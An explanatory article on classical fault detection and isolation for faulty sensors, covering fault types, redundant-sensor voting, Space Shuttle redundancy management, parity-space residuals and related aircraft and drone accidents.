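# Classical fault detection and isolation for faulty sensors, and its use with neural policies

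## How do sensors go wrong, and what must a fault detector do?

Fault detection and isolation is the branch of control engineering concerned with noticing that part of a machine has gone wrong and working out which part. A broken sensor can be harder to notice than a seized motor, because it often keeps producing numbers and the controller keeps acting on them. Engineers have built checks for such faults for some fifty years, mostly by comparing a suspect reading with those of other sensors or with a mathematical model of the machine. Robots whose neural networks turn raw readings directly into motor commands are much newer, and it is not obvious how far the older checks apply to them.

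One bad sensor reading contributed to the crash of a Boeing 737-800 short of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left system itself registered an error. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet. The system classed this reading as valid, so the autothrottle did not switch, even though the right altimeter was working and feeding the correct height to the autopilot.

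At about 2,000 feet the autothrottle went into a mode meant for the last 27 feet of a landing and pulled the engines back to idle. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the glide path as the speed fell. The speed dropped below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet, and was down to 107 knots when the stall warning came at about 460 feet, roughly a minute and a half after the thrust had gone to idle. Someone in the cockpit pushed the thrust levers forward, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled them back. Nine seconds after the warning began the pilots pushed the levers fully forward, and the engines needed almost four seconds more to reach full thrust. This was too late to recover, and nine people died. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) blamed the crew as well as the altimeter, because they had failed to watch the airspeed and had not carried out the stall recovery correctly. But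 the fault was also hard to see, because the aircraft had joined the glide path from above and, as the Board pointed out, low thrust is normal in that phase of a flight.

Two Amazon delivery drones crashed in December 2024. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which draws on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board, a software update had made the drones' lidar (a laser rangefinder) more prone to errors in rain. The faulty readings indicated that the drones were already on the ground, so the software cut power to the propellers, at 217 feet on one drone and, four minutes later, at 183 feet on the other. In both cases, the control logic did roughly what its designers had intended for the height it received. Three people familiar with the programme told reporters that a backup sensor on the previous model might have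 prevented the crashes, which Amazon disputes.

### Fault types as equations

Let z(k) be the true value of a measured quantity at sample k, and y(k) the sensor's reading of it. A healthy sensor gives y(k) = z(k) + n(k), where n(k) is noise, a small random error that averages to zero. A sensor fault is a persistent departure from this equation. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues complain in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* that there is no agreed list of such departures, and they use five basic categories. Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024) count nine in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*. Six types cover most of what follows. In the table, the fault begins at sample k₀, and the last column gives the error without noise.

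| Fault | Reading once the fault is present | Error, y − z |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | y(k) = c | c − z(k) |
| Bias | y(k) = z(k) + b + n(k) | b |
| Drift | y(k) = z(k) + d·(k − k₀) + n(k) | d·(k − k₀), growing |
| Scale-factor error | y(k) = a·z(k) + n(k), with a ≠ 1 | (a − 1)·z(k) |
| Hard-over | y(k) = y_max or y_min, the end of the sensor's range | y_max − z(k) or y_min − z(k) |
| Dropout | y(k) = 0, or no reading at all | −z(k) |

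The last column matters because only a bias or a drift produces an error that doesn't depend on what the machine is doing. An altimeter stuck at −8 feet is wrong by about 2,000 feet at the start of an approach, by less than 500 feet at the height where the stall warning came, and by almost nothing on the runway. A speed sensor with a scale-factor error is correct whenever the robot stands still. So a technician who checks either sensor on a parked machine may find nothing wrong.

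Balaban and colleagues review eight sensing technologies and find that the same few physical causes of faults recur: heat, corrosion, fatigue, bad bonding and loose wires. A platinum resistance thermometer that spends long periods at high temperature can drift by several degrees a year. When the glue under a piezoelectric crystal (one that produces a voltage under stress) begins to fail, less stress reaches the crystal and the reading shrinks, which is a scale-factor error with a below 1. A lead wire that loses contact causes a dropout, often an intermittent one. Intermittent faults can take any of the forms in the table, and Balaban and colleagues rate them the hardest to track and identify.

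The size of an error often matters more for detection than its type. *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines* (Merrill, 1988) divides faults into hard faults, which are large or out of range, and soft faults, which are small errors within the range or slow drifts. Two tests that need very little computation can catch hard faults. A range check rejects physically impossible values, and a rate check rejects jumps faster than the machine could produce. Neither test works for soft faults. For example, a thermometer that drifts by a hundredth of a degree a day passes both tests for years. Engineers need more elaborate methods to detect faults like this.

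A shortage of data on real sensor faults weakens all of this evidence. Balaban and colleagues note that few real faults have been recorded and that particular faults are difficult to produce on purpose, so they added simulated faults to data from a real electromechanical actuator. A detector that does well on such data can find faults of the shapes in the table, but real faults may be messier.

### Why a persistent error is worse than noise

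A controller can live with a surprising amount of noise, because noise partly cancels itself. A persistent error does not, and the difference is easiest to see where a computer adds readings up over time. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, works through the case of a gyroscope, which measures rate of rotation. To get an angle, the computer multiplies each reading by the time step T and sums the results. After n readings, at time t = nT, a constant bias b has contributed an angular error of

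nTb = bt.

Now replace the bias with independent zero-mean noise of standard deviation σ. The expected error is zero. The variances of the n terms add, giving nT²σ², so the standard deviation of the angle is

σ√(Tt).

The error from the bias grows in proportion to time, while the error from the noise grows only with the square root of time. If the bias and noise are the same size (b = σ), the bias causes √n times as much error after n readings. At ten readings a second, that is about 24 times as much after one minute.

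Errors grow faster in position than in speed, because acceleration must be summed twice to get position. *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a US Air Force Academy course text, uses the example of an accelerometer with a bias of 0.02 m/s². After 60 seconds without outside correction, the speed is wrong by 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 m/s and the position by ½ × 0.02 × 60² = 36 m. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s², again at ten readings a second, would typically make the speed wrong by about 0.05 m/s and the position by less than 2 m.

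A fault is a bias that appears after calibration, at an unknown time and with an unknown size, so the computer can't simply subtract it. Woodman notes that a constant bias is trivial to correct this way once it has been measured. White noise contributed more than any other process to drift in his simulations, but those simulations were of working gyroscopes.

Feedback adds a problem separate from summation. Suppose a controller must stop a robot at the 10-metre mark, and the position sensor reads half a metre too high. The controller drives the robot until the reading is 10, so the robot stops at 9.5. It stays there because the reading matches the target, whereas noise of the same size would make it jitter around the 10-metre mark. A stuck sensor is worse because nothing the robot does can change the reading, which in effect opens the feedback loop. If the reading freezes at 8 metres, the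 controller keeps driving the robot forward, past the 10-metre mark, to close a 2-metre gap that never shrinks.

### Detection, isolation and accommodation

Merrill splits the response to a faulty sensor into three jobs. Detection is noticing that some sensor is faulty. Isolation is finding which one. Accommodation is carrying on safely without it, usually by replacing its reading with an estimate. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), adds identification, which means determining the size of a fault and how it changes over time. It also distinguishes a "fault", a deviation from the acceptable condition, from a "failure", a permanent loss of the ability to perform a function, whereas Merrill uses "failure" for both.

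An early engine test that Merrill describes shows all three jobs in their simplest form. In 1974 Wallhagen and Arpasi ran a small turbojet with two sensors, one for rotor speed and one for compressor pressure. Their program detected a fault when a sensor's rate of change exceeded a preset limit several times in a row. Because the program tested each sensor separately, detecting a fault also isolated it. For accommodation, the program replaced the faulty reading with a value from a table, which it looked up using the engine variables that were still reliable. With one sensor lost, the engine held its steady speed to within 1 percent and reached 92 percent of maximum thrust. With both lost, it still reached 87 percent. However, acceleration had to be slowed so that it took 30 seconds instead of 3. The test covered only hard faults.

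At Schiphol the automatic system never detected the fault, although the aircraft had a second, working altimeter that could have been used for accommodation. The same aircraft had had similar trouble on each of the two preceding days. Both times the crew switched off the autothrottle and one or both autopilots and continued safely, so the pilots handled detection, isolation and accommodation themselves.

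A detector can raise a false alarm, which is an alarm when no fault is present, or make a missed detection, which is a failure to raise an alarm in time when there is a fault. The time from the start of the fault to the alarm is called the detection delay, and the acceptable delay depends on the machine. For the Boeing, an alarm within a minute of the thrust going to idle would have given the crew time to recover, but an alarm after two minutes would have been too late. A drone whose motors have just stopped at 200 feet has a few seconds at most. False alarms also do harm, since each one makes the system discard a good sensor and leaves the machine with less information.

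A fault detector must also distinguish a faulty sensor from a faulty machine. If an engine's temperature reading climbs, the thermometer may be drifting or the engine may be overheating, and the two call for opposite responses. Jombo and colleagues call this the most significant challenge in the field. A single reading cannot show which has happened, so the detector needs independent knowledge of what the machine should be doing.

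### The plant model, the state estimate and the residual

That knowledge usually takes the form of a model of the plant, which is the engineers' word for the physical system under control, as distinct from its sensors and its controller. The standard linear model has two equations:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

Here x(k) is the state, a list of the quantities that describe the plant at sample k, such as position and speed, and u(k) is the controller's command. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself from one sample to the next, B describes how commands change it, and C describes which combinations of the state quantities the sensors measure. A sensor fault changes only the second equation, which becomes y(k) = C x(k) + f(k), where f(k) is the error from the last column of the table above. A damaged motor or an overheating engine changes the first equation instead,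 so in principle the two kinds of fault leave different traces.

The controller never has x(k) itself. What it can have is a state estimate, written x̂(k), which is a running calculation of the state from past readings and commands. Once an estimate exists, so does a prediction of every reading, and the simplest residual is the difference between the two:

r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k).

A residual is any signal computed from readings and commands that stays near zero while all sensors are healthy. Jombo and colleagues list noise, outside disturbances and model errors as causes of nonzero residuals when no fault is present, so someone has to decide how large a residual should trigger an alarm.

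All this assumes a controller built around an estimate, and some newer controllers are not. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional design as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. The robot processes its raw sensor data, combines them over time into an explicit estimate of its own state and surroundings, and then plans and moves using that estimate. An end-to-end policy replaces some or all of these steps with one neural network trained to map sensor readings directly to actions. Gammelli and colleagues argue that the robot must still have each of the old functions to some degree. The network's internal values may include something like a position estimate, but no designer put it there and it has no label or units. There is no C x̂(k) to subtract from the reading, so an engineer who wants a residual has to get it another way.

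### A robot on a line

One small example will serve for all the methods that follow. A robot moves along a straight line, and a computer reads its sensors and sends it a command every 0.1 seconds. Its state consists of its position p, in metres, and its speed v, in metres per second. The command u is an acceleration, in metres per second squared. The model is

p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.1 v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1 u(k).

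If the robot is at 2 metres, moving at 1 m/s, and the commanded acceleration is 0.5 m/s², the model predicts a position of 2.1 metres and a speed of 1.05 m/s one sample later. In the matrix form above, A has rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 1), and B is the column (0, 0.1).

The robot has one position sensor and one speed sensor. When both are healthy and noise is negligible, their readings are y_p(k) = p(k) and y_v(k) = v(k), so C is the identity matrix. If the position sensor has a bias of half a metre, it reads y_p(k) = p(k) + 0.5, and if the speed sensor is stuck at 1 m/s, it reads y_v(k) = 1. Neither sensor has a duplicate to compare it with, but the two readings are related because speed is the rate at which position changes.

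## What can voting among duplicate sensors settle?

The aircraft at Schiphol had two radio altimeters, one giving −8 feet and the other the correct height. A program comparing the two readings would have found a difference of about 2,000 feet early in the approach, but that difference alone would not have shown which altimeter was wrong. Engineers use the term hardware redundancy for several sensors that measure the same quantity. The number of sensors mostly determines what comparing them can achieve.

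With two duplicate sensors, software can detect a fault but not isolate it. With three, a faulty sensor disagrees with both of the others while those two still agree, so software can isolate it. Removing it leaves a pair, so software can detect the next fault but not isolate it. A fourth sensor allows one more isolation. This assumes that faults occur one at a time, with enough time between them to remove each bad sensor. If two of four sensors develop the same error together, the vote is tied two against two.

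### Mid-value selection, thresholds and counters

With three readings, the usual method is mid-value selection, which passes the middle reading to the controller. If one sensor fails, the middle reading either comes from a healthy sensor or lies between the two healthy readings. The method works from the first faulty sample, even for a hard-over fault, because it does not need to detect the fault.

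Fault detection runs alongside, and Boeing's *Space Shuttle Orbiter Operational Level C Functional Subsystem Software Requirements* (2007) sets out a typical procedure. The software compares the difference between each pair of readings with a threshold. With three units, a miscomparison occurs when one unit differs from both of the others by more than the threshold at the same time. After N miscomparisons in a row, the software declares that unit failed. One good comparison resets the counter to zero, and a missing sample leaves it unchanged. The counter keeps the software from rejecting a good sensor because of a brief spike. AGARD's *Fault Tolerance Design and Redundancy Management Techniques* (1980), a set of lectures from NATO's aerospace research group, gives values for the F-8, a jet fighter that NASA converted to digital flight control. N was five samples, or 100 milliseconds, and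 the threshold for pitch rate was 4 degrees per second.

The threshold for the difference between two sensors has to allow for the errors of both when they are healthy. If their errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the difference has standard deviation √2σ. The Shuttle's designers allowed each sensor an error of 3σ, so they allowed a difference of 3√2σ, or about 4.2σ, between two sensors.

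A separate rule determines when a sensor that has been voted out can return. In the Boeing requirements, a failed unit returns only if the crew reselects it. Software can instead readmit a sensor automatically after a run of good comparisons, which restores a sensor that had only a temporary fault. But a stuck sensor can also pass that test. For example, an altimeter stuck at 500 feet agrees with the healthy ones whenever the aircraft passes through 500 feet.

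### One drifting sensor among three

Suppose the robot on a line has three position sensors and is standing still at 2 metres. Sensor A reads 2 cm low and sensor B reads 3 cm high, which is normal for them. Sensor C is accurate at sample 0 and then drifts upward by 4 cm per sample. The threshold is 15 cm and N is 3. All values below are in metres.

| Sample | A | B | C | Mid-value | C − A | C − B | Counter for C |
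|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.03 | 2.04 | 2.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 2.03 | 2.12 | 2.03 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 2.03 | 2.16 | 2.03 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 2.03 | 2.20 | 2.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 2.03 | 2.24 | 2.03 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 2 |
| 7 | 1.98 | 2.03 | 2.28 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3: C failed |

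At sample 4, C is too far from A but not yet too far from B, so the counter stays at zero. The alarm comes at sample 7, a detection delay of 0.7 seconds. By then C is wrong by 28 cm, but the output has never been wrong by more than 3 cm. If C drifted a tenth as fast, the alarm would take 4.8 seconds.

The drift moved the output from 2.00 to 2.03 metres well before any difference crossed the threshold. The shift is small here because A and B agree closely, but the threshold allows healthy sensors to differ by up to 15 cm. If B had read 12 cm high, the mid-value would have followed C up to 2.12 metres with no alarm.

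After removing C, most systems average A and B, so half of any new error in either sensor reaches the controller until the difference between the two crosses the threshold. When that happened, the F-8 software held the last good value, and it stopped using both sensors if they did not agree again within 100 milliseconds.

Other voters use a weighted average from the start. In *A Novel Family of Weighted Average Voters for Fault-Tolerant Computer Control Systems*, Latif-Shabgahi, Hirst and Bennett give each pair of readings an agreement score of 1/(1 + (d/a)^q), where d is the distance between the readings, a is the distance at which the score falls to one half, and q sets how sharply it falls. A sensor's weight is the average of its scores with the others. At sample 7, with a = 0.15 and q = 2, the output is 2.05 metres, against 2.03 for the median and 2.10 for a plain average. Latif-Shabgahi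 and colleagues consider weighted averages more trustworthy than a median, but their experiments compared weighted averages only with one another. The median does better in this trace because even a small weight on C lets some of its error through.

Vote-and-remove designs are still in use. *A Fault Integrator Based Vote&Monitor Design for Gracefull Degradation* (Arslan, Tugrul and colleagues) describes one from Turkish Aerospace that removes any signal that stays away from the median for a long time and averages the rest. The team's hand-written tests covered only 62 percent of the design but found three logic errors, so the voting program itself needs careful testing.

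### The odds of losing the vote

Suppose each of three sensors fails within an hour with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is lost if two or more fail. There are three ways to choose the two that fail, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. The total is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.001 this is about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single sensor. AGARD's lectures give 0.001 per hour as the worst case for an entire F-8 channel, including its sensors and electronics.

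The advantage shrinks if nobody replaces failed sensors. Over ten hours, p rises to about 0.01, and the chance of losing the vote rises to about 3 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the chance over one hour.

### Five voters and six faults

The calculation assumes that the software always recognises a bad channel. Davis (1987) tested this assumption in *An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, using a simulation of a helicopter control system at NASA's Ames Research Center. Four computers with dissimilar hardware and separate clocks ran different versions of the same program. The voter received control commands instead of raw sensor readings, but the problem is the same because it must still get one good value from four.

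The separate clocks make comparison harder, because healthy channels now report values from different moments. For a robot moving at 1 m/s, two perfect position readings taken 0.05 seconds apart differ by 5 cm. Davis compared five ways of dealing with this, all running every 50 milliseconds:

- The mid-value voter averaged each channel's differences from the others. It failed a channel whose average stayed outside 4 percent of the signal's amplitude for 20 samples (one second), and readmitted it after 40 samples in a row (two seconds) back inside. With four good channels, it dropped the oldest value and took the middle of the other three.
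- The residual voter used each signal's slope and curvature to project it to the times of the others before comparing them. It judged every channel afresh at each sample and output the most recent good value.
- The first-, second- and third-order extrapolating voters also projected signals to a common time, using one, two or three derivatives. They then projected the output forward to the present.

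Davis injected faults at random until three channels had failed or the voter had indicated three faults, and averaged ten runs for each test. The table gives the results for one control signal with 1 percent noise.

| Injected fault | Faults detected | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at zero | At least 95% by every voter | False alarms below 5%; no faulty channel readmitted |
| Random values | 100% by the residual and extrapolating voters | The mid-value voter missed faults and passed on bad values |
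| Constant drift | 74% by the mid-value voter, 95% by the second-order voter, 100% by the others | The third-order voter did best overall |
| Constant offset | 35% to 88%, depending on the voter | No voter isolated the fault reliably |
| Brief spike | Not meant to cause a permanent failure | The voters mostly ignored the channel only while the spike lasted |
| Stuck at last value, after a step | At least 95% by every voter | Too many false alarms from the residual and first-order voters |

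The mid-value voter produced the cleanest output as long as it had caught the faults. Without faults, its normalised mean square error was 0.0004, compared with 0.003 to 0.005 for the extrapolating voters, which amplified noise. But across all fault types and three noise levels, it detected only 74 percent of faults, while the extrapolating voters detected 91 to 94 percent. With every fault type allowed and 1 percent noise, its error rose to 0.18, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for the extrapolating voters. Davis therefore proposed using extrapolation to find faults and mid-value selection to choose the output, but this combination still needed testing.

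The poor results for constant offsets matter most for sensors, since an offset is a bias. The voters missed most offsets of 2.5 to 10 percent, and larger ones still gave unreliable results. Davis suggested that the tolerances were too lenient. But once two channels had offsets, the voters could not identify the correct pair, and tighter tolerances would not solve that problem. These were short simulated runs of one system, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other machines.

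### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle's avionics had to keep working after one fault and remain safe after a second. Boykin, Thibodeau and Schneider point out in *Evolution of Shuttle Avionics Redundancy Management/Fault Tolerance* that five of everything would have met this requirement most easily. The middle of five readings stays within the range of the healthy ones even if any two are wrong, so nothing has to detect or isolate a fault. Because of the weight and cost, the programme never seriously considered it. Most of the critical sensors, including the rate gyros, came in fours instead. The inertial measurement units (IMUs), which supply attitude and velocity, came in threes. With fewer than five sensors of each type, the Shuttle needed software to detect and isolate faults.

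NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* reports that engineers first planned to discard readings that diverged too far and take the middle of the rest, but the rate gyros showed that this was not enough. In the original design, three gyros fed a mid-value selector and a fourth stood by. In steady flight a gyro reads close to zero, so a gyro stuck at zero looks healthy. If gyros A and B are both stuck at zero and the vehicle starts to rotate at 5 degrees per second, the three readings are 0, 0 and 5. The mid-value is 0, so the controller makes no correction. Gyro C, which is correct, differs from both A and B, so the software declares it failed. It then brings in gyro D, which is also correct, and rejects it for the same reason. In the verification analyses, this made the vehicle unstable during both ascent and entry.

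The first repair used all four gyros. The software compared the two middle values and chose the larger if they differed by more than a set amount, and the smaller otherwise. This kept the vehicle stable, but the output jumped between the two values, and the control thrusters could use up to four times as much propellant. A second repair chose the larger middle value and stayed with it, switching only once if a fault appeared. In simulations, it used 62 to 1,100 pounds less propellant than the first repair. Under the Boeing requirements by 2007, automatic fault detection for the rate gyros also stopped as soon as one of the four became unusable, which left any further fault to mid-value selection and the crew.

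Losing one IMU, however, left only two, so the software used built-in tests to isolate a second fault. These self-checks inside each unit covered about 90 percent of failures. If they did not identify the faulty unit, the software ran further tests of its own, and if those were also inconclusive, it reported a "dilemma" to the crew. Boykin and colleagues report that about 0.7 percent of second IMU faults still could not be isolated, and another 0.15 percent could make the software choose the failed unit.

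Setting thresholds was a constant difficulty because the designers wanted no more than one false alarm in 500 missions, which required thresholds wide enough to hide some real faults. On the sixth Shuttle flight, one accelerometer was noisy throughout, and a stricter detector might have rejected its IMU, even though that IMU navigated well and supplied nearly all of the attitude reference.

All of this was also expensive. Boykin and colleagues count more than 250 approved changes to the redundancy-management software requirements and 255 documented exceptions to the two-fault rule, and wonder whether a fifth set of equipment would have been cheaper. Their argument is persuasive for the gyros, but a fifth sensor helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the others.

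### Faults that duplicates share

A common-mode fault is a single cause that puts the same error into several sensors at once. Even if such faults are a small share of the total, they can defeat the vote more often than independent faults do. If 1 percent of the earlier probability of 0.001 per hour comes from causes that affect all three sensors, these causes alone defeat the vote with a probability of 10 in a million per hour, more than three times the figure for independent faults. A fourth identical sensor would barely reduce that probability.

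An Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, in November 2008 after a fault of this kind. The aircraft had three sensors for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which shows how close the wing is to a stall. Technicians had rinsed the aircraft without shielding the sensors properly, and Flight Safety Foundation reports that water entered at least two of them and later froze. Two stopped moving during the cruise, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to Code7700's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*. Those two readings form the majority in a vote among three, so when the aircraft slows and the true angle rises, a working third sensor becomes the outlier.

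The blocked sensors also disabled the automatic stall protections. The crew, unaware of this, carried out a low-speed check at low altitude and lost control. All seven people on board died, as AIN's *A320 Accident Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports. The French investigators also blamed the crew's improvised procedures.

Shared parts can be less obvious than shared maintenance. The Shuttle had four air-data units, but NASA notes that their measurements were not independent because they came from only two probes. Separating sensors physically helps, but it also makes healthy readings differ, so engineers can rarely get both full independence and tight thresholds. NASA first mounted the Shuttle's rate gyros far apart on a bulkhead, where local vibrations affected them, and eventually moved them together so that their signals would match. Davis's helicopter system instead used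 separate clocks and dissimilar computers, which made voting harder.

### Dissimilar and skewed sensors

Designers can guard against common-mode faults by measuring the same quantity in different ways. For example, a radio altimeter and a barometric altimeter are unlikely to fail from the same cause. But the radio altimeter measures height above the ground, while the barometric altimeter infers altitude from air pressure, so the software must convert between them or accept a wider disagreement threshold.

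Skewed sensors reduce cost and weight because fewer are needed to detect a fault. If three accelerometers lie in a plane and point 120 degrees apart, their readings add up to zero when all are healthy, whatever the acceleration in that plane. A bias of 0.3 m/s² in one makes the sum 0.3 m/s², which reveals a fault. Sensors aligned with two perpendicular axes would need two on each axis, or four in total, to detect the same fault.

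In three dimensions, six gyros mounted at suitable angles can isolate two successive faults. Gyros aligned with the axes would need four per axis, or twelve in total, to do the same. McIntyre and Sebring (1994), in *Integrated fault-tolerant air data inertial reference system*, patented a system of six skewed gyros and six skewed accelerometers for Boeing. Mid-value selection cannot be applied directly to skewed sensors, because they point in different directions and their readings should differ even when none is faulty. Potter and Suman (1986), in *Extension of the midvalue selection technique for redundancy management of inertial sensors*, replaced it with a rule that chooses the estimate with the smallest worst-case error. The Shuttle's designers considered using six skewed pairs of gyros and accelerometers, but according to NASA, no six-gyro system was in production at the time, while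 several suitable conventional systems were. Skewed sensors in one box share its temperature, vibration and power supply, so skewing gives no extra protection against common-mode faults.

Many quantities are measured by only one sensor. The F-8 had three of each rate gyro and accelerometer, but only two altimeters, two Mach meters, and a single vane for sideslip, the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side. When the two sensors in a pair disagree, a model's prediction can sometimes indicate which one is faulty. Voting cannot check the sideslip vane, or the position and speed sensors of the original robot on a line, because none of them has a duplicate.

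## How can unlike sensors check one another?

The robot on a line has no duplicate sensors, but its position and speed readings still constrain each other. Engineers use the term analytical redundancy for known relations like this among different measured quantities and commands. Each line of the robot's model supplies one:

r₁(k) = y_p(k+1) − y_p(k) − 0.1 y_v(k)

r₂(k) = y_v(k+1) − y_v(k) − 0.1 u(k).

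The residual r₁ compares the change in position with the speed reading, and r₂ compares the change in speed with the commanded acceleration. Both are zero when the sensors are healthy and noise is negligible. A parity relation is an equation, such as r₁ = 0, that contains only readings and commands and holds when no sensor is faulty. It does not require a state estimate.

*A Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (Chow, 1980) distinguishes direct redundancy, which relates readings from the same instant, from temporal redundancy, which relates readings and commands from different instants. The three accelerometers whose readings add up to zero have direct redundancy. The robot has only temporal redundancy, so its software must store at least one earlier sample.

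### What each fault does to r₁ and r₂

Let f_p(k) and f_v(k) be the errors in the position and speed readings. The true position and speed cancel, which leaves

r₁(k) = f_p(k+1) − f_p(k) − 0.1 f_v(k)

r₂(k) = f_v(k+1) − f_v(k).

The table follows from these two lines. Drift rates are per second, so a position drift of d adds 0.1d metres at each sample. The last row shows a fault in the plant for comparison. The table leaves out any jump at the moment a sensor sticks.

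| Fault | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias b | b for one sample, then 0 | 0 |
| Speed bias b | −0.1b | b for one sample, then 0 |
| Position drift at rate d | 0.1d | 0 |
| Speed drift at rate d | −0.1 × the error so far, growing | 0.1d |
| Position sensor stuck | −0.1v | 0 |
| Speed sensor stuck at c | 0.1(v − c) | −0.1u |
| Motor delivers u + e instead of u | 0 | 0.1e |

A constant position bias appears in r₁ for only one sample, because after that both position readings contain the same error and their difference is correct again. If the software misses that sample, neither residual will show the bias later. Varga (2017), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, calls a fault strongly detectable only if some residual stays nonzero for as long as the fault lasts.

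A speed bias is easier to detect because it shifts r₁ for as long as it lasts, but the shift is small. A bias of 0.3 m/s shifts r₁ by −3 cm. If noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm in the position readings and 0.05 m/s in the speed readings, r₁ has a standard deviation of 1.5 cm even without a fault, so the bias shifts it by only two standard deviations.

A stuck sensor can go undetected until the robot moves or changes speed. A stuck position sensor gives r₁ = −0.1v, which is zero while the robot stands still. If the speed sensor sticks at 1 m/s while the robot is cruising at that speed, both residuals stay at zero until the robot changes speed.

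Two of the faults also look the same once they have settled in. A position drift of d and a speed bias of −d both give r₁ = 0.1d and r₂ = 0. Either way, the position readings change faster than the speed readings imply, and the later readings don't show which sensor is wrong. The faults differ at onset, when the speed bias makes r₂ jump by −d for one sample. But a bias of 0.3 m/s that builds up evenly over a minute changes r₂ by only 0.0005 m/s per sample, which is far less than the noise in r₂, whose standard deviation is 0.07 m/s.

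With a second speed sensor, the software could identify the faulty sensor by calculating r₁ twice, once with each speed reading. Assuming a single fault, the position sensor is drifting if both values are nonzero. If only one is nonzero, the speed sensor used to calculate it is biased.

### Predicting further ahead

Chow describes using the same relation differently so that a constant bias stays visible for longer. The software starts from one position reading, adds 0.1y_v at every sample to predict later positions, and compares each new position reading with the prediction. If the position sensor develops a 0.5-metre bias after the start, the residual stays at 0.5 metres because the prediction does not use later position readings. A speed bias of 0.3 m/s makes the residual grow by 0.3 metres every second.

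However, noise in the speed readings accumulates too. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s puts the prediction off by about 12 cm after a minute. Chow suggests restarting the prediction periodically, but a restart after the fault copies the position bias into the prediction, so the residual returns to zero. Correcting the prediction a little at every sample avoids the restarts and turns the check into an observer, which the next section covers.

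### Parity space

The robot's relations are easy to find by inspection, but an aircraft's may not be. *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis* (Nyberg, 1997) credits Potter and Suman with defining parity relations in 1977 for readings from a single instant. *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) extended the idea to readings over time. This extension gives a mechanical way to find every linear relation in a model.

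The method starts by writing a window of readings in terms of the state at the beginning of the window. Repeated substitution in the linear model gives

y(k) = C x(k)

y(k+1) = CA x(k) + CB u(k)

y(k+2) = CA² x(k) + CAB u(k) + CB u(k+1),

and so on up to y(k+s). Stack all the readings into one long column Y and the commands into another column U. Let O be the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAˢ, and let H hold the coefficients of the commands. With sensor errors stacked in F, the whole window becomes

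Y = O x(k) + H U + F.

The software knows Y and U, and the designer knows O and H. The state x(k) is unknown, so the designer looks for a column of weights w that cancels it, meaning that wᵀO = 0. The residual is then

r = wᵀ(Y − H U) = wᵀF.

It depends only on the sensor errors, whatever the robot is doing. The set of all weight vectors that cancel the state is the parity space of order s. For the robot with a two-sample window (s = 1), the pieces are:

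| Reading in Y | Row of O (multiplies p(k), v(k)) | Entry of H (multiplies u(k)) | Weight for r₁ | Weight for r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_p(k) | 1, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| y_v(k) | 0, 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |
| y_p(k+1) | 1, 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y_v(k+1) | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

With the weights for r₁, the position terms sum to −1 + 1 = 0 and the speed terms sum to −0.1 + 0.1 = 0. The four readings depend on two unknowns, so there are two independent relations, and any other relation over two samples is a combination of r₁ and r₂.

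The same principle can work without a linear model. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022) derives its relations from a nonlinear model of a cavity in a particle accelerator.

### What a longer window buys

*Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems* (Gustafsson, 2005) gives the number of independent relations as Lm − n for a window of L samples, m sensors and n state quantities, if the readings determine the state and there are no unknown disturbances. The robot has two relations with two samples, four with three and eighteen with ten. But most of these are repeats. With three samples, for example, the four relations are r₁ and r₂ at two successive times.

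Even so, combining them can be useful, because it averages out noise. Adding ten successive values of r₁ gives

y_p(k+10) − y_p(k) − 0.1[y_v(k) + … + y_v(k+9)],

since the intermediate position readings cancel. A speed bias of 0.3 m/s now produces −0.3 metres instead of −0.03. The standard deviation from noise rises only from 1.5 to 2.1 cm, so the bias stands out by 14 standard deviations instead of two. A constant position bias also remains visible for ten samples instead of one. The price is delay, because the speed bias needs a full second to have its full effect.

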